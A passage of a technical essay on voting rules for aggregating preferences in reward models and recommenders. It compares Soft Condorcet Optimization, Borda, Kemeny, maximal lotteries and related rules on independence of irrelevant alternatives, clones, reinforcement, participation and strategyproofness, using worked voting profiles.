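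A pair of options that nobody has compared gets a margin of zero, the same as a pair on which people are evenly split. With enough missing comparisons, no option beats all the others in the available data, even if one would with full data.

Lanctot, Larson and colleagues (2025), in *Soft Condorcet Optimization for Ranking of General Agents*, tested how well different rules recover a true ranking from simulated tournaments. They gave 20 players hidden skill levels and generated noisy four-player games. Maximal lotteries were among the least accurate methods, along with Borda and approval voting. Ranked Pairs did much better when the simulation matched players of similar skill. When at least 59 percent of pairs had never met, their own method, which fits ratings to the available comparisons, was the most accurate. Because these simulations had a true ranking to recover, they are better evidence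 about noisy measurement than about people who really disagree.

Even complete rankings come from a sample of people, and another sample might have produced another result. To reduce this dependence on the sample, Berker, Armstrong and colleagues (2025), in *Designing Rules to Pick a Rule*, propose splitting the voters at random into two groups, applying each candidate rule to both, and selecting the rule whose two rankings differ least on average. A rule that always returned the same ranking would score perfectly, so they admit only rules that treat all voters and all options alike. The method measures how much a rule's results vary between samples, so a designer can't use it to decide whether a cycle should end with option *a* or with a lottery.

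### Replacing the search with gradient descent

Lanctot and colleagues' own method, Soft Condorcet Optimization, approximates Kemeny's rule by giving every option a rating θ and adjusting the ratings to minimise

L(θ) = Σ N(a, b) σ((θ(b) − θ(a)) / τ).

Here N(a, b) is the number of people who prefer a to b, the sum runs over all ordered pairs, and σ is the logistic function from the Bradley-Terry model. The temperature τ sets how large a gap in ratings counts as decisive. If a is rated far above b, each vote for a over b adds almost 0 to the loss and each vote for b over a adds almost 1. The loss therefore approaches Kemeny's count of disagreements as the ratings spread apart. On the nine-voter profile, widely spaced ratings in the order a, b, c give a loss close to 10.

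The Soft Condorcet Optimization loss is a small change from the standard reward-model loss, Bradley-Terry. For a vote that the fitted ratings give probability p, Bradley-Terry adds −log p to the loss, while Soft Condorcet Optimization, with τ = 1, adds 1 − p. An unexpected vote can therefore add at most 1 to the Soft Condorcet loss, whereas the Bradley-Terry penalty has no upper limit. This cap moves the resulting ranking from Borda's order towards Kemeny's.

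Lanctot and colleagues prove that a Condorcet winner receives the highest permitted rating at the minimum of this loss. Up to a constant, the loss equals the sum of M(a, b) σ((θ(b) − θ(a)) / τ), with each pair counted once. A Condorcet winner has a positive margin over every alternative, so raising its rating lowers every term that includes it and leaves the others unchanged. The loss therefore keeps falling until the winner's rating reaches the top of the scale.

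The proof doesn't exclude a tie at the top. In the five-person colour profile, red ties with blue if the scale is narrower than about 2.9τ, because red's unanimous win over green then outweighs its narrow loss to blue. Lanctot and colleagues normally use a scale of 0 to 100 with τ at 1 or ½, which is wide enough to avoid this tie. Their test on this profile put blue first, while Elo, the chess rating system based on the Bradley-Terry model, put red first.

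Finding the minimum is less certain. The loss is not convex, so gradient descent can stop at ratings that are not the best ones. When two options are far apart in the wrong order, the loss is almost flat and the votes on that pair barely move the ratings. In practice the results were good on small and medium profiles. Lanctot and colleagues ran the method on 12,680 PrefLib profiles:

- On the 865 profiles with ten or fewer options, they could compare it with an exact Kemeny ranking. The worst average was for six options, where it reversed 4.3 percent of pairs, or less than one pair in 15.
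- Where a Condorcet winner existed, the method put it first in 92 to 100 percent of cases for profiles of up to 500 options.
- Above 500 options, the figure fell to 56 percent.

The guarantee therefore applies to the loss, not to the training run. If the margins are available, a designer with thousands of options could check directly whether a Condorcet winner exists.

Their largest test used 31,049 online games of Diplomacy, a seven-player board game, among 52,958 players. Fewer than one in 2,000 of the 1.4 billion possible pairs of players ever met. Ranked Pairs and maximal lotteries could not run at this size, even though both take polynomial time. The researchers scored each ranking by how many of the 21 pairs of players in an unseen game it ordered wrongly; guessing would average 10.5. Soft Condorcet Optimization scored 8.10, compared with 8.34 for both Elo and Copeland. A convex variant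 called the Fenchel-Young loss did slightly better, at 8.05, but it is not Condorcet-consistent because it puts red first in the five-person profile. Respecting Condorcet winners therefore can't explain the modest gain over Elo.

Other researchers have since used the method on rankings that come from tests instead of people. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) treats each game as a voter and ranks game-playing algorithms across 19 held-out games and 360 synthetic ones. *Approximating Condorcet Ordering for Vector-valued Mathematical Morphology* (2025) applies the method to image processing. In its basic form, the method rates a fixed list of options and must be refitted when an option is added, whereas a reward model can score a new answer without refitting.

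An and colleagues propose losses of this kind for reward models. Their "Soft Kemeny" loss has the same form as Soft Condorcet Optimization. Their "Soft Copeland" loss also limits the effect of each comparison, and adds a penalty on large gaps between scores:

−y tanh(β(σ(Δ/τ) − ½)) + (λ/2)Δ².

Δ is the gap between the two scores, y is 1 or −1 depending on which answer the annotator preferred, β controls how quickly the effect levels off, and λ sets the penalty.

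An and colleagues prove that the Soft Copeland loss gets the majority's direction right on a single pair. They don't prove that its total over many pairs ranks options by Copeland score, and in general it doesn't. The penalty setting, λ, affects which voting rule the engineer gets. If λ is close to zero, the scores spread out and every comparison contributes nearly the same fixed amount, positive or negative. Minimising the total then means minimising disagreements, which is Kemeny's rule. On the nine-voter profile this gives a, b, c, whereas Copeland's rule gives a three-way tie. If λ is very large, the gaps between scores stay small, the tanh term is nearly linear, and the scores follow the Borda order when every pair has equally many comparisons.

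An and colleagues tested the losses on simulated preferences over five, seven or nine options, with a separate free score for each option. Soft Kemeny always chose the Condorcet winner when there was one, but the Bradley-Terry loss often did not. They did not train a language model.

*Beyond Pairwise* (2025) uses a similar smoothed count to train language models and notes that smoothing also makes training reward confidence. A strict count of disagreements stops changing once the preferred answer scores higher, while the smoothed count keeps falling as the gap widens.

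The table compares the rules for m options. The running times leave out the work of collecting and counting votes.

| Rule | Output | Running time | Data needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copeland | Scores, often tied | About m² steps | The winner of every pair |
| Minimax | Winner | About m² steps | Every margin |
| Split Cycle | One or more winners | About m³ steps | Every margin |
| Schulze | Ranking, possibly with ties | About m³ steps | Every margin |
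| Ranked Pairs | Ranking | Polynomial for a fixed tie-breaking order | Every margin |
| River | Winner and a tree of defeats | Polynomial for a fixed tie-breaking order | Every margin |
| Kemeny | Ranking | NP-hard | Every margin |
| Maximal lottery | Probabilities | Polynomial, by linear programming | Every margin |
| Soft Condorcet Optimization | Ratings | Each pass grows with the number of comparisons; no guarantee of the best fit | Any set of comparisons or partial rankings |

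## Does adding an option change the choice among the others?

The rules compared so far take a fixed list of options, but a language model or a recommender never has a final list. Engineers can always sample more answers to a prompt, and a shop adds products every day. In the five-person colour profile, adding green switches the Borda winner from blue to red. Independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA) rules out such switches, but it is an awkward test because researchers use the name for several different conditions and no rule that respects majorities can satisfy Arrow's version on every profile.

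### What "independence" can mean

The independence condition in Arrow's theorem applies to collective rankings of a fixed list of options. It requires the collective order of a and b to depend only on how each person orders those two.

Luce's condition, from the psychologist R. Duncan Luce, requires the ratio between the probabilities of choosing a and b to stay the same whatever other options are available. The Bradley-Terry model, extended to longer lists, satisfies it because each option's probability is proportional to e^r, so the ratio for a and b is always e^(r(a) − r(b)). The condition is implausible when some options are near-copies of each other. Suppose someone is equally likely to choose a blunt answer or a gentle one, and we add a paraphrase of the gentle answer that they like just as much. Under Luce's condition, each of the three answers now has a probability of one third, so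 adding the paraphrase raises the chance of a gentle answer from a half to two-thirds. *RLHF and IIA* (Xu et al., 2023) argues that training methods that assume this condition can favour responses people do not prefer.

Menu stability requires that removing an option leave the order of the rest unchanged. Sana, Wells and colleagues (2025), in *Quantitative Relaxations of Arrow's Axioms*, treat it as equivalent to Arrow's condition, which is reasonable for any rule that handles short and long lists in the same way. Other rules can satisfy Arrow's condition without being menu-stable. For example, a rule that copied Ana's ranking when there were three options and Bob's when there were two would satisfy Arrow's condition for each length of list, but removing an option could reverse the order of the other two.

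*Borda's Rule and Arrow's Independence Condition* (Maskin, 2024) connects the two conditions by treating an absent option as one that everybody ranks last. In the five-person profile, two people rank red, green, blue. If they move green to the bottom, Borda's scores become 8 for blue and 7 for red, so blue wins. Nobody has changed their order of red and blue, so Borda violates Arrow's condition as well as menu stability.

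A language model can satisfy Luce's condition while its reward model violates Arrow's. Once the rewards are fixed, policy optimisation multiplies each response's base probability by e^(βr), so deleting green from the output would leave the ratio of red to blue unchanged. But if engineers delete green from the comparisons and fit the rewards again, red's reward goes from 0.31 above blue's to 0.41 below it.

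### Why every majority rule fails Arrow's test

By Arrow's theorem, any non-dictatorial rule that always ranks three or more options and satisfies PO must violate IIA. For rules that respect majorities, the cycle in Ana, Bob and Carla's rankings gives a much shorter proof. Ana ranks red over blue over green, Bob ranks green over red over blue, and Carla ranks blue over green over red.

Ana and Bob prefer red to blue. If green is moved to the bottom of all three rankings, red becomes the first choice of two of the three people. Majority consistency then requires the rule to put red first, and so above blue. Since nobody's order of red and blue has changed, IIA requires red to be above blue in the original profile too. By the same argument, moving red to the bottom shows that blue must be above green, and moving blue to the bottom shows that green must be above red, so no ranking can satisfy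 all three requirements.

The proof uses only majority consistency, the weakest condition on the top place, so it covers every Condorcet-consistent rule and plurality. Borda's rule also fails IIA, as the colour profile shows. A pass-or-fail test of IIA therefore can't separate Borda from its rivals, though they differ in when they fail.

If the majority verdicts on all the options form a ranking, a rule that satisfies PMC returns that ranking, and removing an option leaves the rest in the same order. Borda's rule can reorder the remaining options in the same case. A Condorcet winner also stays the winner when any other option is removed. When an option z is added to a list with a Condorcet winner w, a Condorcet-consistent rule still picks w if w beats z, and picks z if z beats everything. It can switch from w to another option on the original list only if z beats w but loses to something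 else.

Foley and Maskin cite IIA as a reason to prefer Condorcet voting to plurality and runoffs. They write that, among reasonable rules, only Condorcet voting and the Borda count always satisfy it, but add in a footnote that Borda satisfies only a weaker version. Their claim about Condorcet voting holds when majority comparisons produce a ranking, which they don't when there is a cycle. Foley and Maskin give evidence that nearly all political elections have a Condorcet winner, so the claim is fair as a statement about who wins those elections.

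Sana and colleagues replace the pass-or-fail test with a score. They remove each candidate in turn, rerun the rule, count how many pairs of the remaining candidates change places, and compare the total with the number that would change in a complete reversal. A score of 1 means that no removal changes the order of the remaining candidates. Of five rules tested on 1,070 Scottish local elections, Borda most often had the highest score. The other four were plurality, two rules that give a point to each voter's top two or top three candidates, and the single transferable vote, which eliminates candidates round by round.

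The study tested no Condorcet-consistent rule, but one of its elections allows a comparison. In Renfrewshire Ward 2 in 2022, Borda's ranking of the five candidates matched the majority preference between every pair, so those preferences contained no cycle. A rule that satisfies PMC would therefore have scored 1. Borda scored 0.93, plurality 0.80 and the single transferable vote 0.73.

### How copies change the result

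Red and green are next to each other in all five rankings, which makes them clones in voting theory. Everyone prefers red to green, so green is a slightly worse copy of red, and adding it moves red above blue under Borda's rule.

More copies make the effect stronger. Suppose k such copies sit directly below red in every ranking, with blue either above the whole group or below it. Red then has the higher Borda score whenever the share of people who prefer blue is less than (k + 1)/(k + 2). One copy can defeat a majority of just under two-thirds, and eight copies a majority of just under 90 percent. Under plurality, copies can instead hurt an option by splitting its supporters' first-place votes.

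Halpern and colleagues point out that a language model's samples for one prompt tend to cluster around a few kinds of answer, with many near-copies that differ only in wording, order or length. How many near-copies of each answer reach the annotators depends on sampling and filtering as well as on preferences. Recommender catalogues also contain near-copies, such as the studio and live recordings of one song, or the same phone charger from ten sellers.

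Voting theorists call a rule "independent of clones" if removing one clone from a group doesn't change whether some member of the group wins or which options outside it win. Döring and colleagues report that Split Cycle and Schulze satisfy this condition on every profile, and that Ranked Pairs and River do so with suitable tie-breaking.

Condorcet consistency alone doesn't provide this protection. In the nine-voter profile, where a beats b, b beats c and c beats a, Copeland's rule ties all three options with one win each. If we add a copy of b that everyone ranks directly below b, then a and b each have two wins and c has one, so c drops out of the tie. Minimax fails when copies form a cycle among themselves. It picks a in the nine-voter profile because a's worst defeat is by only 1. Suppose we replace a with three versions, which three people order 1, 2, 3, three order 2, 3, 1 and three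 order 3, 1, 2. Each version then loses to another by 3, the same margin as b's worst defeat, so b ties for first place.

### Copies that are only nearly alike

These guarantees apply only when every person ranks the copies side by side. Some people will put another answer between two paraphrases, so a practical test has to allow for approximate copies. Procaccia and colleagues developed one, which Halpern and colleagues set out. It starts from a metric ρ, a measure of distance between responses that is small when they are similar. A reward-learning method is robust to approximate clones if, for every tolerance δ > 0, there is a distance ε > 0 such that adding a response y′ within ε of a listed response y guarantees that:

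- y and y′ receive nearly the same reward: |r_new(y) − r_new(y′)| ≤ δ
- every response z already on the list keeps nearly the same reward: |r_new(z) − r_old(z)| ≤ δ

Ordinary Bradley-Terry training fails this test. In the nine-voter profile, a and b tie at 10 points under Borda's rule, so they receive equal rewards. Suppose an engineer adds a paraphrase of c and people are evenly split between the two versions. The content of c now counts twice, and because b does better against c than a does, b leads a by 17 to 14. Adding a paraphrase of b instead would put a ahead by 16 to 14.5. The gap doesn't shrink as the paraphrase gets closer to the original, so the training fails the test however small ε is.

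Procaccia and colleagues' remedy is to weight each response by how much of the space of possible responses it represents. Draw a random point from the space, and let w(a) be the chance that a is the nearest response on the list. The weighted loss is

L(r) = − Σ w(a) w(b) P(a ≻ b) log σ(r(a) − r(b)) + (λ/2) Σ w(a) r(a)²,

where the first sum runs over all ordered pairs of different responses. Copies share one region, so adding another copy divides the region's weight without increasing it. The argument that linked the ordinary loss to Borda's rule now gives a weighted win rate, in which each response also counts as tying with itself. If a, b and c each represent a third of the space, c and its paraphrase get a sixth each, and a and b tie again.

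The result depends on how engineers measure similarity. They usually compare embeddings of the responses, and a different embedding gives different weights. If c represents half the space and a and b represent a quarter each, b wins the nine-voter profile with the same votes. An embedding that places "take the tablets with food" next to "never take the tablets with food" would make these opposite answers share one weight. As Halpern and colleagues put it, the designer no longer has to detect duplicates but must specify when two responses count as close.

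Weighting also doesn't make blue win in the five-person profile. If blue has half the weight and red and green have a quarter each, red's weighted win rate is 0.575 and blue's is 0.55. Procaccia and colleagues' proof assumes that preferences change smoothly with distance, so two nearly identical responses must split the votes almost evenly. Red and green don't, because all five people prefer red to green. Under this assumption, green can't be an arbitrarily close copy of red, even though it is a perfect clone by the ranking definition.

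### Options that are worse for everyone

Green is irrelevant in another sense, since no one would choose it while red is available. An option is "Pareto-dominated" if everybody prefers some particular other option to it. A rule that satisfies PO never chooses such an option, but the option's presence may still affect which of the others wins. Döring and colleagues prove that this can happen under Split Cycle, Ranked Pairs and Schulze, but not under River if ties are broken suitably.

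Their example for Ranked Pairs has three serious options, which we can call p, q and r, and an option p′ that everyone likes less than p. From the largest margin to the smallest, the results are:

1. p over p′
2. p over q
3. p′ over q
4. r over p′
5. q over r
6. r over p

Without p′, Ranked Pairs keeps p over q and q over r, skips r over p because it would complete a cycle, and picks p. With p′, it keeps the first four results, skips q over r because it would complete a cycle through p′, keeps r over p, and picks r. The supporters of r could therefore get r chosen by proposing an inferior version of p.

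Adding p′ does not change River's choice, because p′ loses to p by the largest possible margin. River first keeps p over p′ and p over q. It then skips p′ over q and r over p′, because q and p′ have each already lost a kept contest. Finally, it keeps q over r, skips r over p, and picks p.

Annotators are rarely unanimous, but Döring and colleagues prove a version of River's guarantee that doesn't require unanimity. River also ignores p′ if p does at least as well as p′ against every other option and beats p′ by a margin at least as large as that of any other contest involving p′. This is useful for a list that contains many weaker drafts of a good answer, where most people, though not all, can tell which draft is better.

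### Are maximal lotteries independent?

Maura-Rivero and colleagues list independence of irrelevant alternatives, "in a probabilistic sense", among the advantages of maximal lotteries. They rely on a 2020 theorem by Brandl and Brandt, which applies Arrow's conditions to lotteries instead of single options. Independence then means that the collective preference between two lotteries may depend only on what people think of the options in them. The theorem allows collective preferences to contain cycles, as long as there is always an unbeaten lottery to choose. Under these assumptions, Arrow's conditions and equal treatment of voters lead to maximal lotteries instead of an impossibility.

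The expected margin of one lottery over another depends only on the margins between options that the two lotteries contain, so votes about other options do not affect the comparison. A maximal lottery must at least break even against every option. Removing an option to which it gives zero probability only removes one of these requirements, so the lottery remains maximal.

Adding a Pareto-dominated option also leaves the maximal lotteries unchanged. If everyone prefers y to x, then y beats x and does at least as well as x against every other option. A lottery that gave x any probability would lose to y on average, so x gets none. If y can't beat a lottery, neither can x, so adding x doesn't rule out any lottery that was maximal without it. In the colour profile, blue has probability 1 with or without green.

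The chance of choosing an option still depends on the rest of the list. In the nine-voter profile without c, six people prefer a to b and three prefer b to a, so a has probability 1. Adding c changes the probabilities to 5/9 for a, 1/9 for b and 3/9 for c. The chance of b rises from 0 to 1/9 because b beats c, although nobody has changed their mind about a and b. This also violates Luce's condition, since the ratio of b's probability to a's rises from 0 to 1/5.

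Ghasemi, Seddighin and Seddighin (2026), in *Distortion in Online Voting*, call a random rule "regular" if adding an option never raises the probability of an existing one. They study systems in which options arrive one at a time and a rejected option can't be chosen later, such as recommenders deciding which item to promote. These systems can implement a regular rule if its result doesn't depend on the order of arrival. After each arrival, the system keeps its current choice or switches to the new option, with probabilities set to reproduce the rule's. It can't implement a maximal lottery this way, because if a and b arrive before c, it has already rejected b for certain and can't later choose it with the required probability of 1/9.

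Random dictatorship, which draws one person at random and follows their first choice, is regular. In the nine-voter profile, adding c leaves b at 3/9 and lowers a from 6/9 to 4/9. But random dictatorship gives some probability to every option that anyone ranks first, so it isn't Condorcet-consistent.

Halpern and colleagues report that exact clones of an option don't disturb a maximal lottery, but that approximate clones can, however close they are to the original. Suppose 501 out of 1,000 people prefer answer x to answer y, so the lottery picks x with probability 1. An engineer adds y′, a slight rewording of y. Two people rank y′ above x and x above y. The other 998 rank y and y′ next to each other and are evenly split over which is better. Of these, 499 place x above both and 499 place x below both. Now y′ beats both x and y by 501 to 499, so the lottery picks y′ with probability 1.

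Every Condorcet-consistent rule has to make this switch, because it gives all the probability to a majority winner and so must jump when a narrow majority changes sides. The content of the answer changes completely because two people in a thousand reacted to its wording, though a defender could say the switch is correct because a majority does prefer y′ to x. Borda's rule also puts y′ first, by 1,002 points to 1,000, but the Bradley-Terry rewards of all three answers stay almost equal.

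### Should the other options count?

Maskin argues that some of a third option's influence is useful, because where people rank it indicates how strongly they feel about the other two. If someone ranks z between x and y, their preference between x and y is probably stronger than if they ranked z above or below both. Maskin proves that this holds on average whenever an observer has no advance information that distinguishes the options.

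Suppose, for example, that each person's values for three options are independent random numbers drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. On average, the best option is worth 0.75, the middle one 0.5 and the worst 0.25. In the colour profile, the two people who prefer red to blue rank green between them, so each gains an average of 0.5 from red over blue, for a total of 1. The three who prefer blue rank it directly above red, so each loses an average of 0.25, for a total of 0.75. On these assumptions, Borda is right to choose red because it has the higher expected total value. A rule that satisfies IIA can't use this evidence, because it must ignore where people rank green when it compares red with blue.

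Maskin therefore proposes a modified IIA, which requires the collective order of x and y to stay the same between two profiles only if each person ranks x and y the same way in both and places the same number of options between them. Plurality still violates this weaker condition. In Maskin's stylised version of the 2016 Republican primaries, 40 percent of voters rank Trump, Kasich, Rubio; 35 percent rank Kasich, Trump, Rubio; and 25 percent rank Rubio, Kasich, Trump. Plurality elects Trump, but it elects Kasich if the last group moves Rubio to the bottom, even though no voter ranks Rubio between Trump and Kasich in either case.

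Borda's rule satisfies the modified condition, because the number of places between x and y determines how many more points a person gives to one than to the other. Maskin proves that it is the only continuous rule that satisfies this condition, treats all voters alike and all options alike, responds to added support and satisfies an axiom called ranking consistency. That axiom says that if the rule produces the same ranking without ties for each of several separate groups, the top option must also come first when the groups combine.

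Gendler (2024), in *Non-Borda elections under relaxed IIA conditions*, constructs rules for three candidates that satisfy modified IIA and most of the other conditions but are far from Borda, so Maskin's theorem needs ranking consistency. Maskin also assumes infinitely many voters, but Barokas and Nitzan (2025), in *Borda rule and arrow's independence condition in finite societies*, extend the result to finite groups by adding an axiom against overreacting to small changes in preferences.

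Gendler's rules do not restore Condorcet consistency, because modified IIA conflicts even with majority consistency. In the cycle formed by Ana, Bob and Carla, a rule that treats people and colours alike must tie all three colours. Suppose Bob's ranking changes from green, red, blue to red, blue, green. Red is still directly above blue, so modified IIA requires red and blue to remain tied. But red is now the first choice of two of the three people, so majority consistency requires red to win outright. A designer who accepts Maskin's condition and equal treatment therefore has to give up Condorcet consistency.

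The colour profile also provides a reply to Maskin. The inference about strength of feeling is sound for an observer who can't tell the options apart, and Maskin defends that standpoint because societies choose voting rules before they know the candidates. But an engineer can read the answers. If green is a near-copy of red, its place between red and blue shows only that it resembles red, and the three people who prefer blue may care just as much as the two who prefer red. Maskin's claim that modified IIA prevents spoilers doesn't apply here, because it covers options that take first places from a rival, and green changes the winner without taking any.

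Delemazure, Lang and Pierczyński (2024), in *Independence of Irrelevant Alternatives under the Lens of Pairwise Distortion*, measure how useful voters' rankings of the other options are when choosing between two. In their opening example, 51 percent of voters rank x first, y second and then a hundred other options, while 49 percent rank y first, then the hundred, and x last. The minority probably feels more strongly about x versus y. Borda picks y, while Copeland, like every majority-consistent rule, picks x.

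On less extreme profiles, the other options helped both rules rank a pair. Delemazure and colleagues simulated groups of 30 voters with up to 15 options, using random utilities, distances between points on a plane, and real ratings of bars. For each pair of options, they compared the total welfare of the better one with that of the one the rule ranked higher. Deciding each pair by majority, which satisfies IIA, gave the same average loss however many options there were. The losses from Borda and Copeland shrank as options were added, while plurality's grew. Because Copeland is Condorcet-consistent, a designer can use some of the information from other options without giving up majority winners.

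The possible gain was small, though, because deciding by majority was already close to the best result on average. In one case, when voters and options lay at random on a line, Borda did worse than majority. Sana and colleagues object that the simulations use uniform distributions, which are widely regarded as unrealistic. The objection doesn't apply to the bar ratings, although those came from only 95 people.

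Delemazure and colleagues' worst-case results are less favourable to Borda. In their model, voters and options lie on a line, and an option is worse the greater its total distance from the voters. In a pairwise majority vote, the worse option can win with up to three times the total distance of the better one. The ratio reaches three when half the voters are at y, the other half are midway between x and y, and the tie goes to x. Copeland has the same limit, and adding other options doesn't change it.

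Borda's limit depends on where the other options are. With m options, it is (m + 1)/(m − 1) if a designer spaces the others evenly between x and y, and 2m − 1 if an adversary places them. For ten options, those limits are about 1.2 and 19. In the adversarial case, the other eight options all sit right beside x. Nine voters close to x each rank it one place above y, and a single voter near the middle cancels all nine by ranking y first and x last. A sample of answers from a language model is more likely to be bunched like this than evenly spaced, so an engineer who wants Borda's extra information should first thin out the near-duplicates.

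## What does a rule lose by always choosing the Condorcet winner?

The people who give a system feedback can change, as well as the options. New annotators join, a company merges two datasets, and some users stop giving feedback or give it dishonestly. Borda's rule handles the first two changes well because it only adds up points. Every deterministic Condorcet-consistent rule must sometimes handle them badly. Dishonest feedback is a problem for nearly every rule, but its severity varies from rule to rule.

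### Two groups that agree

Suppose a company has two annotation offices. The first has 18 people, with the same mix of opinions as the nine-voter profile: eight rank a, b, c; six rank b, c, a; and four rank c, a, b. In the second office, six people rank a, c, b and five rank c, a, b.

| Contest | First office | Second office | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| a over b | 12 to 6 | 11 to 0 | 23 to 6 |
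| b over c | 14 to 4 | 0 to 11 | 14 to 15 |
| c over a | 10 to 8 | 5 to 6 | 15 to 14 |

In the first office, the majority preferences form a cycle, and minimax, Ranked Pairs, Schulze and Kemeny all choose a. In the second office, a is the first choice of a majority. Yet when the company pools the votes, c beats both rivals by 15 to 14, so every Condorcet-consistent rule must pick c.

This violates the consistency between groups that Borda's rule guarantees, usually called reinforcement. If two groups voting separately would both choose some of the same options, reinforcement requires them to choose exactly those options when they vote together. Borda's rule ties a and b in the first office and picks a in the second. It also picks a for the whole company, because each option's total score is the sum of its scores in the two offices.

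Changing how a rule resolves cycles doesn't help. *Condorcet-Consistent Choice Among Three Candidates* (Brandt, Dong and Peters, 2024) gives a short proof. Take six people, two for each of the rankings *abc*, *bca* and *cab*. The rule has to pick at least one winner, so suppose *a* is among its winners. Now add three people, two who rank *acb* and one who ranks *cab*. Among these three, *a* is the Condorcet winner. Among all nine, *c* beats *a* and *b* by 5 to 4 each, so the rule must choose *c* alone, even though *a* won in both groups. If the rule picked *b* or *c* from the six, the same argument works with the letters changed.

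Brandt and colleagues also used a computer search to find the smallest group in which the conflict is unavoidable. It has eight people, or five if the rule must treat all people and all options alike. Some versions of minimax avoid the conflict with up to seven people, but only by favouring certain options when they break ties.

Engineers should keep the margins, not just the winners. Margins from two datasets add up, so they can always be used to recompute the pooled result. But a team that tests a model's preferred answer separately in two regions and finds the same winner in both can't conclude that the answer would win overall.

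### Condorcet's 81 voters

The best-known argument against Condorcet winners uses a profile that Condorcet published in 1785. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives it, 30 voters rank A, B, C; 1 ranks A, C, B; 29 rank B, A, C; 10 rank B, C, A; 10 rank C, A, B; and 1 ranks C, B, A. A beats B by 41 to 40 and C by 60 to 21, so A is the Condorcet winner. Borda's rule picks B, with 109 points to A's 101 and C's 33.

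A and B both come last 11 times, but A has 31 first places and 39 second places, while B has 39 first places and 31 second places. So no other choice of points would put A ahead of B unless a second place earned more than a first.

The mathematician Donald Saari argues that B is the right choice, and divides the voters into three groups to show why.

| Group | Prefer A to B | Prefer B to A |
|---|---|---|
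| 10 each of ABC, BCA, CAB | 20 | 10 |
| 1 each of ACB, CBA, BAC | 1 | 2 |
| The rest: 20 ABC, 28 BAC | 20 | 28 |
| Everyone | 41 | 40 |

In each of the first two groups, every candidate comes first, second and last equally often. Saari concludes that the 33 voters in these groups cancel out and that the other 48, who prefer B by 28 to 20, should decide. Borda's rule does cancel the 33 voters, since their rankings give each candidate 33 points. Michel Balinski and Rida Laraki proved that no Condorcet-consistent rule can always ignore such balanced groups.

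A defender of Condorcet can reply that the choice that matters is between A and B, and that 21 of the 33 voters prefer A. The 33 are balanced only when C is included. If C withdrew, the rankings ABC, BCA and CAB would become AB, BA and AB, a two-to-one majority for A. Saari's cancellation therefore depends on C, who loses heavily to both the others, and people who think C should have no bearing on the choice between A and B will reject it.

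The need to remove random errors doesn't support Saari's argument for cancelling. Annotators who guess produce all six rankings about equally often, and these votes cancel in the majority margins as well as in the Borda scores. The two methods differ only over a cycle that runs mainly in one direction. Here it does so by ten to one, which guessing is unlikely to explain.

The argument is hard to settle because insisting on reinforcement for winners already rules out always choosing the Condorcet winner. Peyton Young proved in 1975 that if a rule treats all people and all options alike and lets a large enough group outweigh a small one, it satisfies reinforcement exactly when it awards points by position. With three or more options, no rule that awards points by position always chooses the Condorcet winner.

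### Why Kemeny's rule escapes

Kemeny's rule satisfies reinforcement for whole rankings. A ranking's total disagreements with two groups of voters is the sum of its disagreements with each group, so a ranking that is best for each group is also best for both together. Young and Levenglick proved in 1978 that Kemeny's rule is the only rule that treats all options alike and satisfies both reinforcement and a Condorcet condition for rankings.

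In the example of the two offices, Kemeny's rule ranks a, b, c in the first office and a, c, b in the second. The offices agree on the top place but not on the full ranking, so the ranking version of the axiom doesn't apply, and the company's ranking can be c, a, b. The ranking version therefore does little to help when a system displays only the top answer. It is a reasonable requirement for a feed or a list of search results, where the whole order matters.

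### When taking part makes things worse

Under the participation axiom, a person should never get a worse result by giving an honest ranking than by staying away. Borda's rule satisfies this axiom. When a new person votes, any option they like less than the current winner gains fewer points than the winner does, and so can't overtake it.

Kemeny's rule can violate it with only four people, as Brandt, Geist and Peters (2016), in *Optimal Bounds for the No-Show Paradox via SAT Solving*, found. Suppose three people have voted:

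- Person 1: d, c, b, a
- Person 2: a, d, c, b
- Person 3: b, a, d, c

The best ranking is a, d, c, b, with 6 disagreements, so a wins. A fourth person then joins and ranks c, b, a, d. The four people's own rankings now tie for best, with 10 disagreements each. If the tie-break selects the ranking with d on top, the fourth person gets their last choice, but would have got their third by not voting. The same is true of one of the four people whichever option wins.

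Hervé Moulin proved in 1988 that, with four or more options, every Condorcet-consistent rule that always names one winner violates participation on some profile. His proof needed 25 voters. Brandt and colleagues reduced this to 12 and showed that 12 is the minimum for four options.

The proof uses two consequences of participation. The winner must stay the same if someone who ranks it last leaves, because any change would reward them for leaving. It must also stay the same if someone who ranks it first joins. The proof starts with ten people: two rank a, b, d, c; three rank b, d, c, a; three rank c, a, b, d; and two rank d, c, a, b. Suppose the rule picks a or b. (The argument for c or d is symmetric.) If two people who rank a, b, c, d then join, the winner must still be a or b.

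If the winner is a, the two principles require that a still win after two of the people who rank b, d, c, a leave and someone who ranks a, c, d, b joins. But c now beats each of the others by 6 to 5, so a Condorcet-consistent rule has to pick c. If the winner is b, a slightly longer series of departures and arrivals leads to the same kind of contradiction.

For up to 11 voters and four options, a computer search found a Condorcet-consistent rule under which no voter can get a better result by abstaining. The rule is a table that assigns a winner to each of 1,204,215 sets of margins, and in 99.8 percent of them it picks a minimax winner. Minimax itself can fail this test with four options and seven or more voters, however it breaks ties. With three options and a fixed tie-breaking order, it never fails. A small annotation panel can therefore avoid the no-show paradox in principle, but a public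 recommender with a large catalogue can't.

Few annotators know enough about everyone else's votes to gain deliberately by not voting. The more realistic danger is that an engineer, meaning to help, recruits more annotators from a group that the model serves badly, and the new output suits that group even less. A service that uses a Condorcet-consistent rule also can't truthfully promise its users that more feedback will never count against them. The theorem assumes complete rankings, but accepting partial feedback doesn't avoid the problem, because people who can withhold some of their comparisons can usually withhold them all.

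### How much a lie can gain

People may also submit false rankings. By the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem, nearly every rule that names one winner can be manipulated this way. A rule that outputs a whole ranking might do better, since a lie that improves one part of the ranking for the person telling it may worsen another.

*The Impossibility of Strategyproof Rank Aggregation* (Lederer, 2026) shows that no rule satisfying PMC is strategyproof when there are four or more options. The paper assumes that people want the output to reverse as few pairs of their own ranking as possible, so a rule is strategyproof if no one can ever get a closer ranking by lying. The proof by hand covers nine voters and most larger groups, and a computer check extends the four-option case to three voters or more. With three options, Kemeny's rule is strategyproof if it breaks ties suitably.

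Lederer illustrates the problem with five people who rank four options:

- Person 1: a, b, c, d
- Person 2: c, d, a, b
- Person 3: d, b, a, c
- Person 4: b, c, d, a
- Person 5: a, d, c, b

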